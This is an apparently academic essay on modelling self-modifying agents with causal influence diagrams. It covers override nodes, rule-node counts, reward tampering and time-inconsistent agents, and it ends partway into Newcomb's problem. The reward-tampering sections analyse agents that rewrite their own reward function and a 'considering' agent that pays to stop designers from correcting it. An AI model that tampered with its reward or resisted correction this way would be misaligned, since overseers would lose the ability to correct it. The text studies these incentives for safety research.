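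The method makes the agent choose even in situations where its choice has no effect. Suppose the later self can see R2 as well as O2. R2 has five values and O2 has two, so the later self could be in any of ten situations when it chooses X2, and it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic rules to choose from. Its choice has an effect only in the two situations where R2 is "free". Qi and colleagues object that standard algorithms waste time on situations like the other eight. Nielsen and Jensen (2013) add in *Representing and Solving Asymmetric Bayesian Decision Problems* that redundant values tend to hide the structure of the problem.

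Both papers extend influence diagrams so that the available options can vary. Qi and colleagues attach a *framing function* to each decision, which lists the options for each combination of things the decision maker knows. Nielsen and Jensen draw dashed *restriction arcs* from the variables that limit a decision, and add labels to show when a node is present. They still add a dummy value, "no-decision", to two nodes in their main example to avoid duplicating part of the graph. *Decision analysis networks* (2018) introduces another type of graph, which allows restrictions between the values of variables. Every influence diagram has an equivalent graph of this type.

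I don't think framing functions or restriction arcs can replace the override node here. A framing function depends on what the decision maker knows, and restriction arcs are a subset of the information links, so either would require the later self to know that an earlier action had changed its rule. An agent might well not know this, and the override node works whether or not it does. Moving to a different type of diagram also means giving up theorems about incentives proved for causal influence diagrams. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams are poorly suited to problems where an earlier outcome changes the structure of the graph, and suggest decision trees and game trees as more flexible, though less compact.

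The closest precedent for the override node in AI research is *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. Its model adds a function that takes the agent's policy and the current state and returns the probability that each action actually occurs. If some actions are forbidden in a state, for example, the function sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the rest. If a policy chooses a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, forbidding c raises the probabilities of a and b to 0.625 and 0.375. This kind of function can also represent a damaged robot arm or a policy that engineers have compressed to fit on cheaper hardware.

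That function takes the whole policy as input, whereas A2 receives only the letter that the later self chose. If the policy chooses c, the input c doesn't determine how likely a and b were, so A2 can't reproduce the 0.625 and 0.375 for every policy. An override that depends on the policy needs an arrow from a node that contains the policy.

The modeller also has to distinguish an override that replaces the later decision rule from one that changes the letter the rule chooses. Suppose the fault in the matching problem swaps the agent's chosen letter, again with probability 0.2. If the later self doesn't know whether the fault has occurred, the best it can do is copy, and step 2 is worth 0.8. If it does know, it chooses the wrong letter whenever the fault is present, the fault swaps it for the right one, and step 2 is worth 1. With the original fault, where A2 applies "invert" to O2 and ignores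 X2, step 2 is worth 0.8 whether or not the later self knows. Similarly, a robot can sometimes compensate for a damaged arm, but not if the fault replaces the process it would use to compensate.

### Choosing between the wirings

Whether an agent should modify itself can depend on which wiring is used. Suppose the agent's unmodified rule at step 2 is "always a", and it loses 0.1 by installing another rule. In the computed wiring, leaving the rule alone is worth 0.5 and installing "copy" is worth 0.9, so the agent should modify itself. In the override wiring, leaving R2 at "free" lets the later self choose any rule. It chooses "copy" and gets 1, so the agent should not modify itself.

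The two wirings differ in what an unmodified agent can do. Under the override wiring, the later self finds the best rule on its own, which makes self-improvement look useless. The computed wiring is therefore better for working out whether a program would gain by rewriting a bad piece of its own code. The override wiring is better when the agent can still choose but something, such as a broken actuator or a supervisor, comes between its choice and the result.

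The override wiring also can't be used to predict what a rewired agent would try to do. When an installed rule is in force, X2 has no effect on utility, so every value of X2 is equally good, the diagram gives no reason to expect one over another, and only A2 is meaningful. X2 also still belongs to the same agent, with the same utility nodes. If the later self might have a different goal, the modeller should treat it as a separate agent, which takes more than an override node.

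A diagram with several later decisions can use different wirings for different decisions. For example, if a program can rewrite its navigation code but not its planner, the modeller can model the navigation steps as computed and leave the planning steps as free decisions.

### Three decisions and more

A model with three decisions needs nodes for two later rules, R2 and R3. If each action can set only the rule for the next step, the modeller connects them in the chain X1 → R2 → X2 → R3 → X3. X2 must then include both a letter and a setting for R3, so in the computed wiring the rules in R2 must produce both.

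One possible value of R2 is "copy, then install invert". An agent that copies at step 1 and installs this rule earns 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, one less than the maximum. The agent loses the reward at step 3 by installing invert at step 2, but it made that choice at step 1, when it picked the rule for step 2.

The chain is enough if every action names the next rule. In the 2016 model, an agent leaves itself unchanged by naming its current policy again, which works because policies have the same form at every step. In a diagram with three decisions, a rule for step 2 produces a letter and a rule, while a rule for step 3 produces only a letter, so the agent can't reuse its step 2 rule at step 3. To leave itself unchanged, it has to keep the rule that step 3 already had, so the diagram needs a node for that rule.

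The same need arises when the first action can directly change the rule for step 3. A program might schedule a patch that takes effect at step 3 and leaves step 2 untouched. The diagram must then represent the rule for step 2 after the first action, the rule for step 3 after the first action, and the rule for step 3 after the second action. An arrow from the earlier version of the step 3 rule to the later one carries the rule forward when the second action doesn't change it.

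The rule for decision k can have a new version after each of the k − 1 decisions before it. For m decisions, this gives 1 + 2 + … + (m − 1) = m(m − 1)/2 rule nodes, compared with m − 1 when one rule passes from each step to the next.

| Decisions (m) | Rule nodes, one rule handed forward | Rule nodes, every later rule separately changeable | Extra nodes if modifying is a separate decision | Extra nodes if later actions stay free |
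|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 45 | 9 | 9 |

The number of arrows grows similarly. With m decisions, handing one rule forward adds 2(m − 1) arrows in the computed wiring, while separate changes add m(m − 1). For ten decisions, that is 18 arrows compared with 90.

A modeller can use fewer nodes by keeping a single node for each later rule and drawing arrows into it from every earlier action. The table for R3 would then use the second action's choice of rule if there is one, and the first action's choice otherwise. This takes only m − 1 nodes, but no node represents the rule for step 3 as it stood between steps 1 and 2. The agent can't observe that version at step 2, and an analyst can't intervene on it. If a fault might change the rule during that interval, the modeller probably wants the extra node.

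So far each action has included both a letter and a modification. Some real systems separate the two. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) studies agents made of a fixed language model and the software around it, including prompts, tools and the code that coordinates them. It divides the agent's work into tasks for users and self-modification tasks. In a self-modification task, the current agent uses material about its failures to generate a change to that software.

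To represent this, the modeller adds a decision node M1 for the modification at step 1, M2 for the one at step 2 and so on. This adds m − 1 nodes, since the last step doesn't need one. Each modification can then depend on information that wasn't available when the agent chose its letter. The paper points out that an update changes the agent that will generate later modifications. R2, the rule in force at step 2, therefore governs both M2 and X2 and needs an arrow to each.

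### How fast the rules multiply

Forty-five rule nodes is a lot to draw, but a computer can handle a graph of that size. The number of values in each node is a much bigger problem.

Suppose that in the matching problem with one rule handed forward, each rule outputs a letter and the entire next rule. With one step left, a rule outputs only a letter for a and a letter for b, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 rules. With two steps left, each output is a letter and one of those 4 rules, so there are 2 × 4 = 8 possible outputs for a and 8 for b, which makes 8 × 8 = 64 rules. With three steps left, there are 2 × 64 = 128 possible outputs for each, which makes 128² = 16,384 rules.

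| Steps left | Possible outputs | Rules that produce a letter and the next rule | Ordinary policies without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 128 | 16,384 | 64 |
| 4 | 32,768 | 1,073,741,824 | 256 |

If N(k) is the number of rules with k steps left, then N(k) = (2N(k − 1))², which equals 2 raised to the power 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2. In a diagram with four decisions, R2 has three steps left, so it has 16,384 values. The agent has to choose among 1,073,741,824 rules at step 1. With ten decisions, R2 would have 2¹⁰²² values, or about 4.5 × 10³⁰⁷.

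The number of rules grows even faster with more observations or actions. With three letters instead of two, there are 27 rules with one step left, 531,441 with two, and about 4 × 10¹⁸ with three.

There are 64 rules for two steps, compared with 16 policies in the original problem, because a self-modifying agent can use its choice of rule to remember O1. It can install one rule after seeing a and a different rule after seeing b, so its second letter can depend on both observations. In the original problem, the agent's rule at step 2 can't depend on O1, because there is no arrow from O1 to X2. An ordinary agent that remembered O1 could be in four situations at step 2, so it would have 4 rules for step 1 and 16 for step 2, which also makes 64 policies.

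For any number of steps, self-modification gives this agent exactly the same range of behaviour as a perfect memory for the letters it has seen. A rule that installs further rules amounts to choosing a letter for every sequence of observations the agent might have seen so far. With k steps there are 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2 such sequences, and two possible letters for each. The computed wiring stores all of this memory in the values of the rule nodes, which the graph does not show.

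In the matching problem this extra behaviour doesn't help, because the two steps are unrelated. Of the 64 rules, only the one that copies the letter and installs "copy" after either letter earns the full 2.

Most systems can't install arbitrary rules, so the modeller needs to list only the ones the agent can reach. With the switch, R2 has two values. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) gives a related result for systems that change how they learn, which also depends on what the system could become. Certain guarantees that hold for any data distribution survive self-modification if and only if there is a uniform limit on the capacity of everything the system could come to learn with.

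### Policies that choose policies

The count above starts at the last step, where a rule produces only a letter, and works backwards. If the number of steps is unlimited, there's no last step to start from. Every rule produces a letter and another rule of the same kind, so the definition of the set of rules refers to the set itself.

No finite set satisfies this definition. If there were N rules, the same counting would require N = (2N)², which no positive whole number satisfies. An infinite set works in the matching problem, as long as each rule depends only on the current letter. A rule is then an infinite table that gives a letter for every finite sequence of observations.

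With only two decisions, memory can make it impossible for even an infinite set to contain every possible rule. Suppose that at step 2 the agent remembers what it did at step 1, including which rule it installed, so there is an arrow from X1 to X2. A rule for step 2 must then give a letter for every combination of the current letter, the previous letter and the installed rule. If there are N possible rules, there are 4N combinations, so there must be 2⁴ᴺ rules. This is impossible because 2⁴ᴺ is larger than N, even when N is infinite.

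Everitt and colleagues' 2016 proof that some policies must lack names has the same basis, because a policy's input history includes the policies the agent installed earlier. The proof also holds for infinite sets of policies.

For two decisions, the simplest way to avoid circularity is to separate modifying from acting. If M1 installs the rule and X1 is only a letter, the arrow from X1 to X2 carries only that letter. The agent can then be in four situations at step 2, so there are 16 rules. But if the agent needs to remember at step 2 which rule it installed, the model has to use names for rules, as the 2016 model does.

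When rules have names, the value of R2 is only a label such as "copy", so an action never has to contain a whole rule. Suppose there are four names and the agent at step 2 remembers its full action at step 1. It then has 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations to respond to, so there are 65,536 possible rules. The agent can install only the four that have names.

Names also work when the number of steps is unlimited, because a rule can refer to itself. Take three names for the matching problem:

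- "Steady" copies the letter and names "Steady" again.
- "Lapse" copies the letter and names "Broken".
- "Broken" inverts the letter and names "Broken" again.

Over ten steps, an agent that starts with "Steady" earns 10, one that starts with "Lapse" earns 1, and one that starts with "Broken" earns 0. Every rule node has three values, however many steps there are. Without the restriction to names, each step would allow (2 × 3)² = 36 rules that map the current letter to a letter and one of these names.

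The names can also be computer programs, as in the 2016 model. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes Orseau and Ring's model of agents that the environment computes. They treat the agent and its action as the same thing, so the history is a sequence of agents, and the hardware limits the length of the initial program. In a diagram, this would be a chain of rule nodes with no separate nodes for actions. If the same limit applied to every later program, each node would have finitely many values, though still a great many, since there are about two million strings of 20 bits or fewer.

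Another option is to assume the answer to the recursive part. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines a goal as recursively corrigible if an agent with that goal accepts updates and has reason to create only agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible. To use the definition, the paper takes as given the set of actions that create agents without such goals. A modeller could likewise mark the installation of certain decision rules as harmful without specifying everything those rules would later install. The diagram could then show whether the agent has a reason to choose a harmful installation, but not what would happen several steps later.

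Names limit what the agent can do, so a careless list can change the answer. If "copy" isn't on the list for step 2, the best installed rule is worth 1/2 instead of 1, and the agent may appear to have no reason to modify itself. A suitable list exists, because the 2016 result shows that the best policy can always have a name, but the modeller still has to find it. Names also don't reduce the number of nodes. A causal influence diagram is a finite graph, so if the agent runs indefinitely, the modeller has to choose the last step to draw.

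## Adding nodes when the objective can change

Some modifications change the later self's objective but leave it free to decide how to pursue that objective. A diagram can represent these by making the objective a node and giving each self its own utility nodes. Neither wiring for rule nodes works as well, because the computed wiring removes the later self's choice and the override wiring keeps the earlier self's objective.

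*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), a revision of a 2019 paper, has the most detailed diagram of this kind. The paper is about *reward tampering*, in which a reinforcement learner interferes with the process that produces its reward. The letters here differ from the paper's to avoid confusing rewards with rule nodes. The calculations for the matching problem are new.

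### The reward function as a variable

A reinforcement learner's reward usually comes from a computer program that takes information about the state of the world and returns a number. Everitt and colleagues call this program the *implemented reward function*. It runs on a physical machine, so the agent may be able to alter it. For example, a bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code with the right sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use the bug to set its own score.

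The diagram starts from a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. It has m time steps but only m − 1 actions, because the agent doesn't act after the last state. For m = 3, the modeller builds it in four steps:

1. Draw the states S1, S2 and S3 and the actions X1 and X2. Each state and the action taken in it have arrows into the next state. Information links run from S1 to X1 and from S2 to X2.
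2. Add F1, F2 and F3 for the reward function in place at each step.
3. Draw arrows into F2 from F1, S1 and X1, and into F3 from F2, S2 and X2. The tables for these nodes cover both the agent's interference and any updates by the users.
4. Add a utility node for each step, U1, U2 and U3, with arrows from that step's state and reward function.

The full version also has a node for the *intended reward function*, which would encourage the task the users have in mind. This node has arrows into the implemented reward functions because the users' updates depend on it.

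The agent can now increase its reward at step 2 in two ways. It can change the world, as the users want, along the path X1 → S2 → U2, or change how the program scores the world, along X1 → F2 → U2. Not every change to F2 is tampering, since the users may want the agent to visit them and receive a correction. Everitt and colleagues therefore ask the modeller to list the conditions under which the users expect the implemented function to match the intended one. The agent tampers if it influences the function by breaking one of these conditions.

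*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) includes a simpler diagram that also has one reward-function node per step. The paper notes that a modeller could instead treat the reward function as part of the state and draw a single node for both. This coarser graph is still accurate, but it merges the two paths, so an analyst can't use it to distinguish tampering from doing the task.

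### Scoring the future with the current function

Let r(S; F) be the reward that function F gives to state S. A standard reinforcement learner at step k maximises the expected value of

r(Sₖ₊₁; Fₖ₊₁) + r(Sₖ₊₂; Fₖ₊₂) + … + r(Sₘ; Fₘ).

Each state is scored by the function in place when it occurs, so the agent can gain by installing a more generous one, like the hedonistic agent in the 2016 model. *Current-reward-function optimisation* uses today's function for the whole future:

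r(Sₖ₊₁; Fₖ) + r(Sₖ₊₂; Fₖ) + … + r(Sₘ; Fₖ).

Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines. The agent simulates the states that would follow from each plan and scores them all with Fₖ. The scores might be higher under a different Fₖ, but the agent can't change Fₖ because it is already fixed when the agent acts at step k.

The agent must be able to score states it has never visited, so its designers have to give it access to the reward program and tell it which part of the world is that program. This adds an information link from Fₖ to Xₖ to the diagram. A model of rewards learned from experience isn't an adequate substitute. If an agent using one alters its reward function by accident and then receives a high reward, a good model will learn to predict high rewards for tampering, and the agent will plan to tamper again.

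### A separate agent at each step

Under this scheme, self 1 scores S₃ with F₁ and self 2 scores the same state with F₂. One utility node for S₃ can't hold both scores, so the modeller needs two. Let U(k, t) be the reward that self k gives to the state at step t. Its parents are the state Sₜ and the function Fₖ.

These nodes should be divided among separate agents, one for each self, because a single agent maximises the sum of its utility nodes. Suppose that in the matching problem, the agent at step 1 can install a constant function for step 2 that gives a score of 2 whatever letter the agent names. If it installs this function and copies at both steps, self 1's function gives 1 + 1 and self 2's gives 2, for a total of 4. If it leaves the original function in place, the three nodes add up to only 3. In a diagram with one agent, that agent would therefore install the constant function, although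 self 1 gains nothing by its own standard. With separate agents, self 1's calculation excludes the later self's score.

Self k has a utility node for each later state, so it has m − k of them. The total across all selves is (m − 1) + (m − 2) + … + 1 = m(m − 1)/2 utility nodes. For m = 3, the three nodes are U(1, 2), U(1, 3) and U(2, 3).

Everitt and colleagues' three-step diagram has six reward nodes, one for each of the two selves at every step. Self 1 can't affect U(1, 1), and self 2 can't affect U(2, 1) or U(2, 2), so these three nodes don't change what either self should do. The sums in the paper's algorithms start at the step after the decision, so they include only the other three rewards.

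| Time steps (m) | Actions | Reward-function nodes | Utility nodes needed | Utility nodes with every step drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 45 | 90 |

The modeller can also drop the last reward-function node, because no self acts after that step and no earlier self uses that function. In the matching problem, each payoff arrives in the same step as the action, so the numbering shifts by one. Two decisions still need three utility nodes: U(1, 1), U(1, 2) and U(2, 2).

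### Planning for a change of objective

An agent that always uses its current reward function may work against its earlier plans. For example, if the function first rewards rocks and later rewards diamonds, the agent may push rocks into a goal area and then remove them to make room for diamonds. This is *time-inconsistency*. Everitt and colleagues say an agent can either consider or ignore it when planning.

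A *considering agent* uses the realistic forecast from the 2016 model, so it expects each later self to follow the function it has by then. The diagram for this agent contains the path

X1 → F2 → X2 → S3 → U(1, 3).

The first action can change the next function, F2, which changes what self 2 does and therefore the state that self 1 cares about. This path represents Omohundro's argument, because it gives self 1 a possible reason to protect its objective. The arrow from F2 to X2 is only an information link. Such a link wasn't enough to represent the switch when both selves had the same goal, but here self 2's rewards depend on F2, so self 2 has a reason to act differently when F2 changes.

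An *ignoring agent* plans as if it will control every later action and will never observe a later reward function. The diagram for its plan at step 1 has one agent, which chooses both X1 and X2 and owns only U(1, 2) and U(1, 3). It has no link from F2 to X2, so the path disappears. The ignoring agent replans this way at every step, using the reward function it has at that step. The modeller needs a separate diagram for each plan, and no single diagram shows what the agent will do if its function changes. To find that out, the modeller has to take the first action from each plan in turn.

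In the matching problem, suppose the agent copies at step 1 and can keep the function for step 2, change it to reward mismatches, or replace it with the constant function. The table shows the total each kind of agent expects.

| Function at step 2 | Standard agent | Considering agent | Ignoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards matches | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rewards mismatches | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Pays 2 for any letter | 3 | 1 to 2 | 2 |

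The standard agent installs the constant function. The considering agent has no reason to change anything, because a later self with a constant reward might name any letter. The ignoring agent is indifferent to whether its reward function changes, like the ignorant agent in the 2016 model.

This indifference can be harmful. If changing the function to reward mismatches at step 2 saves the agent 0.1 in effort at step 1, the ignoring agent expects a total of 2.1 and makes the change. Its later self then names the wrong letter, so the total under the original function is 1.1. The considering agent foresees this and leaves the function alone.

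The same indifference is useful when the designers want to correct a mistake. Suppose they meant to reward mismatches and will fix the function before step 2 unless the agent gives up 0.1 reward to stop them. The considering agent calculates 1.9 if it stops them and 1 if it doesn't, so it stops them. The ignoring agent calculates 1.9 if it stops them and 2 if it doesn't, so it lets the correction happen. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two agents depends on whether it's more important for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. An agent can combine the two approaches by considering some changes and ignoring others, but it would have to tell which changes come from the user.

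Earlier analyses that Everitt and colleagues cite suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore time-inconsistency and that some variants of SARSA may naturally consider it. Q-learning values an action as if the agent will choose the best action afterwards, while SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next.

An ignoring agent can also keep putting off a reward and end up with nothing. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give an example where the agent can stop at any step and collect a reward that grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 and so on. The agent cares only about the current step and the next one. At each step it plans to wait once more and then stop, but at the next step it makes the same plan again. They also prove that if an agent's weighting of rewards over time changes only slightly, the loss, as judged by the first self, is limited by the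 accumulated differences between the weightings. However, small changes can add up over many steps, and in their worst case the loss comes close to the limit.

### Three assumptions about the reward function

The considering agent has reason to protect its function only if it can't use the function for something else. Everitt and colleagues make three assumptions that rule out other uses:

- **Private:** The implemented reward function doesn't affect the state directly, so there is no arrow from any reward-function node to a state.
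- **Uninformative:** Given the current state and action, the reward functions reveal nothing more about the next state. The diagram has no arrow from the intended reward function to a state.
- **State-based:** The reward for a step depends on the state at that step and not on which function is then in place. There is no arrow from Fₜ to U(k, t) when t and k differ.

Together, these correspond to modification-independence in the 2016 model. Under all three, the only goal a considering agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. The function can change and still count as preserved, as long as every policy that is optimal under the later function is also optimal under the earlier one. In the matching problem, raising the reward for a match from 1 to 10 preserves the objective, but switching to the constant function doesn't, because it makes every policy optimal.

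Ignoring agents do not have any goal of influencing the reward function if it is private and state-based. The function doesn't also have to be uninformative, because these agents plan as if they will never see a later function. The standard agent may have a goal of tampering whether or not these three assumptions hold, unless its function already gives every state the maximum reward.

The considering agent's result fails when the new function is informative, as in this variation on the matching problem. Suppose the second letter appears only after the agent has named its guess, but a supervisor knows it in advance. If the agent provokes a reset at step 1, the supervisor installs a function that rewards naming that letter. Without a reset, the later self has to guess, and the agent at step 1 expects a total of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. With a reset, the later self can tell from its new function which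 letter to name, so the expected total is 2, even by the original function. The considering agent therefore provokes a change to its own objective to learn the letter. The ignoring agent expects 1.5 either way.

If the function isn't state-based, both kinds of agent may tamper. Suppose the original function also gives a bonus of 1.5 if the function in place at step 2 rewards mismatches. The original function then resembles the one in Omohundro's first exception, which refers to its own stored representation, and the diagram gains an arrow from F2 to U(1, 2). By switching the function, the considering agent gets 1 + 0 + 1.5 = 2.5 instead of 2. The ignoring agent expects 1 + 1 + 1.5 = 3.5, because it also expects to name the right letter.

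The privacy assumption fails when others can read the reward function and react to it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. They acknowledge that all three assumptions may fail to some degree in practice and recommend judging each case separately.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the three kinds of agent with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its reward at each step is

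(diamond parameter × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock parameter × rocks in the goal area).

Each of the two parameters is either −1 or +1 and has its own tile in the grid. A parameter flips when the agent stands on its tile. Another tile represents the user. When the agent visits it, the diamond parameter becomes +1 and the rock parameter becomes −1, as the user intended. The game starts with a reward function that wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The users expect the agent's visit to correct this because they assume that the agent will neither walk around the user nor step on the parameter tiles.

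An optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything. An optimal considering agent keeps the function it started with, so it avoids both the user and the parameter tiles and gathers rocks. An optimal ignoring agent gets corrected and gathers diamonds, because it doesn't avoid the user or go out of its way to change the parameters.

Suppose the grid holds two rocks and one diamond, and each agent has finished its work. The scores per step would be as follows.

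| Agent | In the goal area | Reward it receives | Score by the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 rocks, 1 diamond | 3 | −1 |
| Considering | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Ignoring | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |

The considering agent does worst at the intended task because it protects a function that was wrong from the start. In the 2019 version of the example, the parameters begin at the intended values and there is no user tile, so the designers want the agent to protect them.

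The ignoring agent's success depends on the layout. It doesn't look for the user, so it gets corrected only if the user is on its path. The 2019 version warns that such an agent would walk over the parameter tiles if they were on its shortest path, even though this would reverse its objective. For similar reasons, it wouldn't maintain or repair the user's ability to correct it. The designers could add a penalty for stepping on the tiles, but the paper leaves open whether anyone can specify such penalties reliably in a more complex environment.

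The analysis so far concerns optimal agents. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, reports an experiment with trained agents in a different version of the grid. Movable words describe the reward, as in the puzzle game Baba Is You, and there are more rocks than diamonds. The standard agent quickly learned to push the reward word and collect rocks. The agent using its current reward function didn't tamper, so it received less reward but did much better at collecting diamonds. It had learned separate estimates of future rocks and future diamonds, and it maximised whichever the current words rewarded. The experiment shows that this kind of agent can work without an explicit planner, at least in a small world where the designers have told the agent which objects define the reward. The experiment didn't compare considering agents with ignoring agents.

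### Solving for several selves

Separate selves have no shared utility to maximise, so the analyst looks for an *equilibrium* instead of a single best policy. An equilibrium is a set of decision rules, one for each self, in which no self can do better by changing only its own rule.

The idea comes from economics. *Variance strikes back* (2025) traces it from Strotz's early work on time-inconsistency to Pollak and to Peleg and Yaari, who modelled such problems as games between a person's selves at different times. Lattimore and Hutter apply it to artificial agents whose selves weigh early and late rewards differently.

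In one example, self 1 can stop at the first step for a reward of 4, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, self 2 chooses between a reward of 3 at the second step and a reward of 1 followed by 3 at the third. Self 1 multiplies the rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2, while self 2 multiplies those at the second and third steps by 3 and 1.

| Outcome | Rewards | Value to self 1 | Value to self 2 |
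|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| Continue, then take 3 | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

Self 1 wants to continue and have self 2 wait, but self 2 would take the 3, so self 1 stops and gets 8. If self 1 could bind self 2 to wait, it would get 9, so it would give up as much as 1 to do so. In the terms of *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021), an agent that binds itself solves for a global optimum, and one that takes its later selves into account solves for an equilibrium. A modeller can represent binding with a rule node in the computed wiring. If the earlier self can change only the later objective, the later self needs to remain a separate agent.

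Lattimore and Hutter prove that a single compromise objective can't always replace the objectives of the two selves. Suppose self 2's immediate reward falls from 3 to 1. Self 2 now prefers to wait, so self 1 continues and gets 9. Making one option worse has made continuing more attractive. This can't happen with a single agent that maximises one weighted sum, because if stopping was the best option before, it is still the best after an alternative gets worse.

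The analyst can solve many such problems by *backward induction*, which Everitt and colleagues use for the considering agent. The analyst finds the best last action for every combination of state and reward function, then uses those results to find the best action one step earlier, and so on back to the present. With 100 states, four settings of the reward function, five actions and ten time steps, the analyst compares 9 × 100 × 4 × 5 = 18,000 expected values. The ignoring agent's plan requires only 9 × 100 × 5 = 4,500, because it uses one reward function throughout. The analyst also doesn't have to predict how the reward function will change, though the agent has to make a new plan if it changes.

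Backward induction requires an order in which the analyst can solve the decisions. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) uses Koller and Milch's *strategic relevance*, which identifies the other decision rules that an agent may need to know before it can find its own best rule. In the three-step diagram, self 1 needs to know self 2's rule, but self 2 doesn't need to know self 1's because it already sees the state and its own reward function. The analyst can therefore solve self 2's decision first.

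If an earlier self does something that affects a later self's reward but that the later self can't see, each self's best decision rule may depend on the other's. The analyst then has to solve for both rules together. Hammond and colleagues give a similar example with two separate agents, a job applicant and a hiring algorithm. The algorithm sees whether the applicant went to university but not whether they are hard-working. Its best rule depends on which applicants go to university, and that depends on whom it hires.

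There may also be several equilibria, some of them implausible. In the matching problem, suppose self 2 always inverts, whatever its reward function is. Self 1 then gets a total of 1 whether or not it makes self 2 reward mismatches, so doing so is one of its best responses. If it does, inverting is a best response for self 2. Neither self can gain by changing its own rule, although self 1 would get a total of 2 if it left the function alone and both selves copied. This equilibrium is implausible because it depends on self 2 also inverting when it rewards matches, which it would have no reason to do if the situation arose.

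Hammond and colleagues extend *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a standard way of excluding such cases, to influence diagrams. In this kind of equilibrium, the rules must be optimal even in parts of the game that the agents never reach. Backward induction finds such equilibria, and in this example it leaves only the one in which self 1 keeps the original function.

There can be more than one subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the only choice at step 1 is between the function that rewards mismatches and the constant function, self 1 expects 1 from the first and anything from 1 to 2 from the second, because a later self with a constant reward gets the same reward for every letter. Lattimore and Hutter find the same problem in their example of the agent that keeps waiting, where the agent stops at step 1 for 1/2 in one subgame-perfect equilibrium and at step 2 for 2/3 in the other. They prove that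 at least one such equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions, but choosing between several requires a further assumption. An analyst who reports a single prediction for a considering agent should therefore say how its later selves break ties.

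## Modelling policies that others can read or override

A decision rule normally affects the world only through the actions it produces, but it can also have effects of its own. A trading partner might inspect a program's source code before dealing with it, or a supervisor might simulate a robot's policy and block the robot if the simulation goes badly. The diagram then needs a node for the rule or policy even if the agent never modifies itself. Arrows run from this node to the actions and to whatever responds to the policy.

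### A payment for being committed

Suppose an onlooker inspects the agent between the two steps of the matching problem and pays 0.8 if the rule for step 2 is visibly "always a". Installing a rule still loses the agent 0.1. The modeller starts from the override wiring, in which R2 is either an installed rule or "free", and adds a utility node P for the payment. P has one parent, R2, which gives the path

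X1 → R2 → P.

As calculated earlier, installing "always a" for this payment makes step 2 worth 1.2, compared with 1 for staying free to choose, so the agent installs the rule. It also earns 1 at step 1, for a total of 2.2. None of the 16 ordinary policies earns more than 2, because the onlooker pays only for an installed rule. In the 2016 model, every self-modifying policy is equivalent to some ordinary one, but that result assumes that nothing responds to the modification.

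The new arrow has to start at R2. If it started at A2, the letter the agent names, the onlooker would pay whenever the agent named a. A free agent that copies would then be paid half the time, so step 2 would be worth 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 and the agent would have no reason to commit. If the arrow started at X1, the onlooker would pay for the attempt to install the rule, whether or not it succeeded. This makes no difference if installation always works. But if installation fails a quarter of the time and leaves the agent free, committing is worth 0.75 × 1.3 + 0.25 × 1 − 0.1 = 1.125, while the diagram with the arrow from X1 gives 1.325.

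An onlooker can also misread the rule, which the modeller represents by adding a chance node between R2 and P for the onlooker's belief. Let v be the probability that the onlooker recognises an installed "always a", and f the probability that it mistakes a free agent for a committed one. Committing is then worth 0.4 + 0.8v and staying free is worth 1 + 0.8f, so the agent commits only if v − f is more than 0.75. With v = 0.9 and f = 0, committing is worth 1.12 and staying free is worth 1, so the agent commits. If f rises to 0.2, staying free is worth 1.16, because a free agent sometimes gets the payment by being mistaken for a committed one, and the agent no longer commits.

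### Readings taken before the agent acts

In that example the agent can change its rule before anyone reads it, but in other cases somebody reads the agent before it first acts. The best-known such case is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. We assume the predictor is wrong 1% of the time.

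The agent's choice can't cause the prediction, so a diagram with no other link between them would make the predictor's success a coincidence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, add a *hidden state* s, which holds information about the agent that the agent itself can't see. In the graph for a single step, s has arrows into the action a and the percept e, and a has an arrow into e:

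P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a).

In the graph for many steps, s has an arrow into every action and every percept, and each action and percept has an arrow into all the later ones. If h is the history before step t, the joint probability is

P(s) × ∏ P(aₜ | s, h) × P(eₜ | s, h, aₜ).

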